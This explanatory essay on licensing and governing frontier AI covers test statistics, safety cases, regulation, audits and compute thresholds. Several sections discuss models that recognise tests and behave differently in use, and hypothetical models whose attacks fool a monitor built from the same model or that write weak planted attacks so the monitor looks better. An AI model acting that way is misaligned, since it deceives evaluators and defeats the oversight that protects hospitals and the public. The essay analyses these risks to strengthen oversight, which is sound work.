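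This mainly undermines reliability, because predicting a model's behavior from test results assumes that it will act the same way after testing. Containment is mostly unaffected. Regulators also have a reason to want at least a partial explanation, such as evidence of how the model behaves when researchers suppress its internal signs of being tested. The double-standard objection therefore succeeds against a ban on all AI that nobody can fully explain, but it does not rule out asking for more evidence about a model than about a nurse, just as hospitals ask for more evidence about a surgeon than about a porter.

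### Matching the standard to the decision

How much understanding an institution should demand depends on what could go wrong, whether it could be corrected, and what power the decision gives one group over another. When people can detect a serious harm early and stop it, good corrective control may be enough without an explanation. When the harm is permanent, correction comes too late, so the institution needs evidence beforehand. Power matters separately from harm. A model that sorts benefit claims determines whether a particular person can pay the rent, and that person is entitled to know what counted against them.

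Institutions also need to justify their power to refuse a model. A temporary refusal is usually easier to reverse than a release, so less understanding can justify it, though a hospital that goes without a useful tool for a year cannot recover the benefits it missed. The pairings in the table are the ones that the arguments and precedents best support, but no law prescribes them and several are disputed.

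| Decision | Stakes and reversibility | Power exercised | Standard to demand | What is contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model to draft newsletters | Low, and staff can correct mistakes | Hardly any | Corrective control | Very little |
| An agency uses a model to sort benefit claims | Serious for each claimant, and reversible only if appeals are quick | Direct power over individuals | Reliability and corrective control, with an account of the factors that counted | Whether better results can excuse factors that claimants cannot follow: Chomanski thinks they sometimes can, and Danaher is more worried |
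| A hospital lets an AI agent maintain its network | High, and nobody can recover leaked records | Power over patients who had no say | Containment and corrective control, with reliability for the permitted tasks | Whether strong containment makes up for weak evidence of reliability: Nadella's approach suggests that it largely can |
| A regulator approves a model that runs only on the developer's computers | High, and the developer can withdraw the model but not undo the harm | Exposes the public to a risk it did not choose | Reliability and corrective control, with a partial explanation if the model may recognise tests | Whether partial explanations are dependable enough to count as evidence |
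| A regulator allows a developer to publish a model's weights | High and irreversible | The same exposure, permanently | Reliability even when attackers modify the model, because the developer's control ends at publication | Whether any present evidence is good enough, and how much weight to give the benefits of open research |
| A state lets a model choose whom to attack or detain | Extreme, and often irreversible | The state's power to use force | All four standards | Whether the lack of an explanation rules out such use, or approval by a well-informed human can make up for it |
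| A regulator delays or restricts a model | Varies, and usually reversible | Power over the developer and would-be users | Reliable evidence of a specific danger, without an explanation of its cause | How to count the benefits that people lose while they wait |

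## Working out how much confidence tests and safety cases give

The applicant's model behaved well in every conduct test. Before the Model Licensing Office can treat this as evidence of reliability, it has to work out how often the model could still misbehave in use. If the tests closely resemble real use, the calculation is short, and it shows that no practical amount of testing can rule out very rare failures. The tests give even less assurance if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

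### What a run of clean tests can show

Suppose a model fails each task with the same probability *p*, and one result does not affect the next. It passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The Office wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

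(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A hundred tests with no failures put the bound at about 3%, and 3,000 put it at about 0.1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. If people used the model 100 million times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day. That would matter little if the failures were misspelt names, but it would be serious if they were attempted break-ins.

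The Office could not run three million tests anyway. The applicant's model works for days at a time, so even if each test took only one day, finishing within ninety days would require running more than 33,000 copies at once. Reading the transcripts to judge the results, at ten minutes each, would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people.

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. In 1993 two papers explained how little testing can establish about critical software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

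Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If the software runs for *t* hours without failing, that observer should give it even odds of running for another *t* hours without failing. By the same reasoning, three million clean tests would give the Office even odds that the model gets through its next three million uses without failing, which would take about 43 minutes at 100 million uses a day.

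An observer can be more confident after a short test only if they were already confident before it. A developer might cite its good record to justify that earlier confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten sound models in a row would therefore leave about an 8% chance that the eleventh is unsound. This estimate applies only if the new model resembles the old ones, but the applicant's model has already surprised everyone with its hacking ability.

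When a test reveals a failure, the developer usually retrains the model and tests it again. The earlier clean results then lose much of their value, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, since testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

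These figures also apply only to the conditions tested, so 3,000 runs without a failure on a tidy simulated network are weak evidence of how the system would behave in a hospital with old machines and hostile visitors.

### When the model may recognise the tests

Models can now tell tests from real use much better than chance, and a simple calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model is unsound. Suppose also that a sound model never fails a test, while an unsound one fails 5% of the tests it does not recognise as tests and passes all the others.

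The model then passes 100 tests. Let *c* be the chance that an unsound model would have done so. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that this model is unsound is now

0.2*c* / (0.2*c* + 0.8)

The value of *c* depends on what the model recognises.

- If it recognises no tests, it passes each one with probability 0.95, so *c* = 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The chance that it is unsound falls from 20% to about 0.15%.
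- If it recognises each test independently with probability 80%, it fails a given test with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Then *c* = 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and the chance that it is unsound is about 8.4%.
- Perhaps something gives away the whole suite, such as a grading program that leaves the same traces in every test. If there is an 80% chance of this, *c* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95^100, or about 0.801. The chance that the model is unsound is then about 16.7%.

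| What an unsound model recognises | Chance the model is unsound after 100 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.15% | Practically zero |
| Each test independently, 80% of the time | 8.4% | 0.001% |
| The whole suite or none of it, with an 80% chance of the whole suite | 16.7% | 16.7% |

If recognising one test does not help a model recognise the others, the Office can compensate by running more tests. About 510 clean results would then give it as much reassurance as 100 from tests the model could not recognise. But if one clue gives away the whole suite, more tests of the same kind barely help. An unsound model that could not recognise the suite would almost certainly have failed by the hundredth test, so nearly all the remaining danger is that the model is unsound and can recognise the suite. A run of 1,000 clean results is no stronger evidence against that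 than a run of 100.

Real test suites probably fall somewhere between these cases, but their tests tend to share software, simulated networks and a style of writing, so there is a serious chance that a model would recognise the whole suite. The Office could discard the few transcripts in which the applicant's model wrote that it was probably being tested, but this would solve the problem only if the model always wrote that down when it recognised a test.

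Nobody can look up the right starting probability either. An official who began with a 50% probability that the model was unsound, instead of 20%, would still be at about 44% after 100 clean tests from a suite that the model probably recognises. The calculation is more useful for deciding what evidence to seek next than for producing a number for the licence. Suppose another check would expose half of all unsound models, whether or not they recognise tests, and would never flag a sound one. A clean result would cut the 16.7% to about 9.1%. Further tests from the old suite could not lower it that far, however many were run.

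Internal evidence might provide such a check. The developer's specialists could suppress the model's internal representations linked to being tested and run the suite again. A clean result would be encouraging only to the extent that the specialists had found all the relevant representations and not damaged the model's other abilities.

Records of real use also avoid the problem, because there is no test for the model to recognise. The Office could license the model for 10,000 tasks a day for a month. If those 300,000 tasks produced no failure, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 100,000. However, the hospitals would have to be able to notice failures, and some patients would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected. The model might also behave differently once it had more access or better opportunities to misbehave.

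The Office could instead limit deployment so that it needs less confidence in the model. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it has done in tests. If a plant needs to be safer than that, its designers must add separate protection. A licence could similarly deny the model access to patient records until there is better evidence.

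### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The 3/*n* rule treats each test only as a pass or fail, but recent methods get more information from each one. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, can often produce a failure by searching hard for it, which shows that the failure is possible. But, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability".

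A model's answers to the same question vary because it chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next piece of text, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers let it choose partly at random and made each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

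Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often enough to study. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give each of those answers. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

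The estimates largely agreed with brute-force estimates but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out questions to which 10,000 attempts had produced no harmful answer, so it could not check the method on the rarest failures. The method also requires another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and access to the weights of the model being tested. Angell and colleagues studied single questions, not agents that work for days.

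They also found that small changes in wording can make a harmful answer far more likely. When they had another model paraphrase a question about spreading xenophobia in 25 ways, the most effective version raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An Office that tested only the original wording would have greatly underestimated the risk.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) deal with this variation between questions by forecasting the highest probability that any one of them will produce the unwanted behaviour. They estimate this probability for each prompt in a small sample and look at how the highest value grows with sample size. In their method, the logarithm of that value shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

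Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 10^−4 chance of producing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−3 chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would produce a failure about 2% of the time. The researchers fit this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in their sample, so an unlucky sample can make the forecast inaccurate.

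When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts about dangerous substances to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release the model. The trend held for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the sample. The Office, with perhaps 1,000 prompts and 100 million uses a day, would have to extend the trend 100 times further. The forecasts also assume that real users ask questions like the testers', but attackers deliberately ask different ones.

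Outsiders without access to the weights have fewer options. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a second model to construct a well-defined population of prompts, then concentrated their tests on the prompts that produced increasingly severe behaviour. They estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, using as few as 200 evaluations. The resulting probabilities allow a fair comparison between models, but they apply to the constructed prompts, so a hospital could not use them to forecast what would happen on its own network.

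None of these methods solves the problem of evaluation awareness. If a prompt looks like a test, even a perfect estimate of how the model responds to it may not predict how the model behaves outside tests.

### How a safety case combines the evidence

By now the Office has test results, a forecast of rare failures, perhaps some internal evidence, and a list of proposed limits. A safety case brings this material into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing. The basic parts of a safety case are a claim, the support for it, and an argument for why the support is good enough. A large case divides its main claim into smaller ones, each with its own argument and support.

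The table shows an invented excerpt from the applicant's safety case. The monitor is a program that watches the model and halts it when it appears to attack something.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When hospitals use the model under the licence, fewer than one task in 100,000 ends in an attack that the monitor misses |
| Argument | Such an attack requires the model to attempt it and the monitor to miss it. Multiplying the two rates gives at most 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 |
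| Support for few attempts | The model completed 3,000 realistic tasks without attempting an attack, so the upper bound is 3/3,000 = 1/1,000 |
| Support for few misses | The monitor caught all 300 attacks that testers planted, so the upper bound is 3/300 = 1/100 |
| Assumptions | The model behaves in use as it does in tests, and the monitor catches its real attacks as often as it caught the planted ones |

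When the case is set out this way, officials at the Office can see what they would have to disbelieve to reject the claim. They can also see how much the claim depends on multiplying the results of the two sets of tests, since neither set supports a figure anywhere near one in 100,000 on its own.

Doubts add up as a safety case grows. If the main claim depends on five supporting claims and the Office is 95% sure of each, it may be only 75% sure that all five hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established method called Assurance 2.0 to this problem. It covers how to check that the argument is logically sound, how to treat the risks that remain, and how to work out numerical confidence in the main claim from confidence in its parts.

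### Supports that fail together

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor is no worse at catching the model's real attacks than at catching planted ones. If the developer built the monitor from the same model, disguises that the model judges convincing may also fool the monitor, which might then miss half of the real attacks. The rate of missed attacks would rise to 1/1,000 × 1/2, or one in 2,000, which is fifty times the figure in the claim. If the hospitals ran 10,000 tasks a day, they would face up to five missed attacks a day instead of one every ten days.

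Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three such programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in a given hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

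In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody, just as pupils at opposite ends of an examination hall often get the same question wrong.

Testing will rarely settle whether two safeguards are independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times more often than independence would imply. A century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

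Evaluation awareness could undermine both supports in the applicant's case. The model may have attempted no attacks in 3,000 tasks because it recognised that it was being tested. If testers also used the model to write the planted attacks, it might have recognised that exercise too and written clumsy ones, making the monitor look better than it is.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle such an assumption, by estimating the probability that it holds and supposing that the system fails whenever it doesn't. If the Office is 90% sure that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, it should then be no more than 90% confident in any claim that depends on this, however many tests the developer adds. They also warn that combining different kinds of evidence, such as a good development record and a long test without failures, justifies more confidence than either kind alone,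 but not dramatically more.

### OpenAI's move towards safety cases and the objections

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI was still developing a framework to codify the practice. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that such a case could cover. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse and misalignment when it releases them.

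Applying the method to training as well as release makes sense, since a model can do damage inside the company that is building it. It also brings OpenAI closer to what *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended, which was that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. A case that OpenAI writes and approves itself is weaker evidence than one that outsiders have tried to break.

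Some critics doubt that developers can make a strong enough case. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that companies have less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance, and are unlikely to stop scaling up their models if they fail. The paper argues that a clear written argument would still help people judge and improve a company's safety policy, even if it fell short of high confidence. That is a good reason to ask for safety cases, but not to grant a licence whenever a developer submits one.

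*Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds significant limitations in the safety cases proposed by alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. It proposes rebuilding these cases using the methods of established safety engineering. This would improve the arguments, but safety engineers have not solved the problem of rare failures either. Littlewood and Strigini quote a standard for aircraft software that sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a product met one. The standard relies on good practice and documentation instead.

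A further objection is that people who set out to show that something is safe tend to find that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for more than thirty years. A developer may feel much the same about a frontier model after 3,000 clean tests, even without a long record of use. The Office could counter this by asking some of its own staff to assume that the model has attacked a hospital and work out how the safety case failed to prevent it.

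## Getting evidence that does not depend on the developer's word

The applicant wrote the safety case for its own model. It chose the 3,000 tasks, ran them, judged the results and picked the transcripts to send to the Model Licensing Office. The applicant may have done all this honestly, but if the Office had no other source, it would know only what the applicant had told it.

An institution knows something independently of the developer if it would have noticed had the developer been wrong. To check this, an assessor can take one important claim, such as that the monitor caught all 300 planted attacks, and ask how the Office would have found out if the monitor had caught only 280. Someone would have had to obtain the raw records or repeat the exercise. That person would need the skill to spot the 20 misses, no stake in the result, and a director able to delay the licence. American bank supervisors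 already ask that anyone who challenges a bank's model have competence, independence and influence. But a bank has to show these reviewers its model, whereas an outside regulator may first need the power to demand access.

### What regulators can demand

Among the bodies that oversee frontier models in Europe and the United States, the EU's AI Office can demand the most. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of what it can do, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes. Developers that refuse access or supply misleading information risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That risk makes their statements somewhat better evidence. Officials still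 have to start with the developer's documents, but the Act lets them evaluate a model themselves if the documents leave compliance in doubt, or to investigate a systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on what developers choose to write down. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or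 serious injury, according to LexBlog. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not set a standard that the framework has to meet. An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) noted that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak precautions. Legislators had also dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits.

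*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends this approach. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 requires the companies, which have most of the expertise, to disclose what they do, and legislators can use that evidence to write better laws later. The report concedes that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. These are fair arguments for a first law, but they offer little help to an official who has to rule on a particular model by a fixed date.

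New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. No other state has required such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

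California may go further. In November 2026, a state report recommended that California set baseline standards itself, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still only recommendations. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that U.S. Representative Lori Trahan has released a revised FRONTIER Act that would create a federal minimum.

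The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can compel documents and testimony without any new law. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has described it truthfully. The agency's powers may be most useful in combination with the state laws, because once a developer has to publish a safety framework, investigators can compare its written promises with its internal records.

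### Whether computing power picks out the right models

Legislators needed a simple way to define a frontier model, and most chose the amount of computation used to train it. The case for this measure, set out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is that more computation generally brings lower loss, greater capability and more risk, and that regulators do not have to measure a model again each time someone fine-tunes it. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations. An American executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26, which California and New York also use.

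In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. California's definition may therefore miss most of these models, depending on what his figure and the definition's threshold each count.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified on social media that the company's figure includes post-training. The company's figure and California's count therefore appear to cover the same stages of training, so the comparison is broadly fair. If Kaplan had counted only pre-training, the full totals might have been well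 over the line.

The total could still depend on which computation is counted. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* points out that developers now use a lot of computation for work that the usual counts omit, such as having one model write training data for another. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, while a larger model uses 3 × 10^25 to write practice problems. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the practice problems and 1.2 × 10^26 with them, so the same model could fall on either side of California's threshold.

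Kaplan also wrote about most models, not all. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations. If one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and has to publish a framework. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a frontier model, so a very capable Claude model below that threshold could legally be released without one. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that something similar had already happened when reliance on the threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

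Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the line to 10^25, although it expects the change to affect it more than most other developers. That would help for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold in about fifteen months, and the line would need lowering again.

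Developers usually keep these computation totals secret for competitive reasons, so the number that determines whether the law applies to a model also comes from its developer. California could address this by changing the law's definitions. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the statute, the department should favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A test of ability would track danger more closely than computation does, but nobody can run one before the model is trained.

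In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and computation thresholds designed around pre-training missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. Regulating the whole company would also cover models it uses only internally. But it could miss a small new firm with one dangerous model. A regulator could use both methods, with a computation threshold for identifying early whom to watch and the power, which the European Commission has, to add any model whose abilities warrant it.

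backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about international agreements, many of which would depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. If strong models need less computation than people thought, someone could train one on a cluster that nobody is watching. The same commenter replies that the most dangerous abilities may still require 10^26 operations or more.

### Who tests, and who pays them

The power to demand records achieves little without people who can interpret them. Government testing institutes employ some of these people. Britain's AISI investigated the July 2026 incident in detail, but it had no power to demand the training records it needed to test its suspicion about the cause. Ministers created AISI without legislation, and its access depends on developers' consent. Rost points out that if a developer refuses, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Testers who depend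 on consent also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

The American testing centre also works by agreement with developers. It has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't tell what it finds or whether anyone acts on the findings.

Some developers have begun to offer closer access. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much of the company's research AI performs. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun. He also wants legislation to provide for embedded evaluators. People who work alongside a developer's staff can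 see failed experiments and hear disagreements that rarely make it into a finished report. But until a law requires this access, the company can end it. Outside scrutiny can still lead to changes. METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

Private auditors could do much of this work, but whoever pays them could influence their findings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency. Ball's proposal would have to avoid the same problem. Private bodies would certify developers that volunteered, and in return the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The government would authorise and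 oversee several competing certifiers. Competition might make them quicker and more expert than a single agency, but it could also reward the most lenient, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

California is starting to take a similar approach. Its governor has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

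Audits can range from a brief review of documents to a permanent on-site presence. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. The lowest involves a time-limited audit of a system. At the highest, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Auditors would need deep access to confidential information, because companies can't safely publish everything that matters and most readers would need an expert to interpret it.

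If an auditor spends two weeks at the applicant's offices reading documents the applicant selected, the Office could take a clean report as evidence that the documents are consistent, but not that they are complete. The annual audits that Illinois will require are too infrequent to meet the highest level.

Regulators and auditors compete with developers for a small group of experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ball, who each wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. These moves are not improper, but a regulator should know how many of its staff could find a serious flaw in a safety case, and what would happen if two of them left. It could test this by planting an error in an old safety case and asking the staff to review it.

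| Institution | What it can compel | Who tests the model | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, source code and access to the model | Its own staff or experts it appoints | Order changes, restriction or recall, and impose fines |
| California, and New York from 2027 | A published framework and incident reports | The developer | Seek penalties if the developer has broken the law |
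| Illinois from 2027 | Similar duties, with annual audits from 2028 | The developer, with independent auditors checking from 2028 | Enforce the duties to report and undergo audits |
| UK AISI and its American counterpart | Nothing, because access is voluntary | Their own staff | Advise the developer and the government |
| FTC | Documents and testimony | Nobody | Act against unfair or deceptive practices |

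### Six arrangements side by side

In April 2026 Rost compared six ways of governing AI by asking the same six questions about each. The questions were whether an arrangement:

- justifies its decisions in terms that the people under it could accept (legitimacy)
- has an independent body that can obtain information, demand reasons and impose consequences (accountability)
- lets outsiders correct or halt the system (corrective control, which Rost calls corrigibility)
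- lets the people affected contest decisions (non-domination)
- leaves decisions to the lowest level of government that can handle them (subsidiarity)
- would keep working if one part failed (resilience).

Rost based the answers on laws, official reports and published research, and gave each answer one of four ratings. From left to right, the table runs roughly from systems that overseers can easily understand to systems whose abilities may exceed the overseers' own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, falls outside this order. Rost included it because people often propose it as a model for AI.

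| Question | Sentencing software in American courts | American regulation of medical AI | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections | UK AISI | Laboratories' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrective control | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
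| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Rost argues from these cases that disclosure removes the opacity caused by secrecy, as it would with the sentencing tool COMPAS, but not every other kind. Disclosure helps less with medical AI, because the American regulator's reviewers can assess any one device but cannot keep up with all of the more than 1,250 it has authorised. Rost thinks disclosure stops working when a system can affect its own evaluation. An evaluator with every weight and training record may still not know how a model will behave in use if the model behaves differently under test. Rost finds a related failure when a laboratory writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets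 the results, because no independent party receives the disclosure.

Rost treats self-policing laboratories and models that recognise tests as cases in which disclosure is not enough. A legislature can do much more about the first problem, because it can appoint an outside tester immediately, but no law can stop a model from noticing a test.

A nuclear inspector from the IAEA can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without being cleverer than the engineers who run the plant. But tests of an AI model can show only that it has an ability, not that it lacks one. Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to a centrifuge count, and Anthropic's figures suggest that it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

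Rost offers all this as hypotheses. One analyst both designed the framework and gave the ratings, and another might well disagree about the borderline ones. It is also hard to separate the effect of capable systems from that of weak institutions using the totals. Leaving out the IAEA, the cases in the table have 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 strained or failing ratings, in that order. The 6 is for the voluntary commitments, and without them there is hardly a trend. Medical AI does best even though it is more complex than sentencing software, probably because its regulator has a long history and can order recalls.

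Later laws have made several ratings out of date. Rost rated the voluntary commitments as failing on accountability because no outside body could check what laboratories reported or impose consequences, and as strained on corrective control because nobody could force laboratories to withdraw a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had all these powers over developers that offer their models in the EU. Illinois will add regular outside checks in 2028.

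The EU now needs separate ratings for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Its powers over general-purpose models have taken effect, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems that Rost also had in mind. AISI's failing rating for corrective control still applies because developers are not required to cooperate.

### Whether insiders can speak

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical risks when they report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell directors and officers about the reports at least quarterly. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists New York's RAISE Act as one of the few frameworks with no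 whistleblower protections.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

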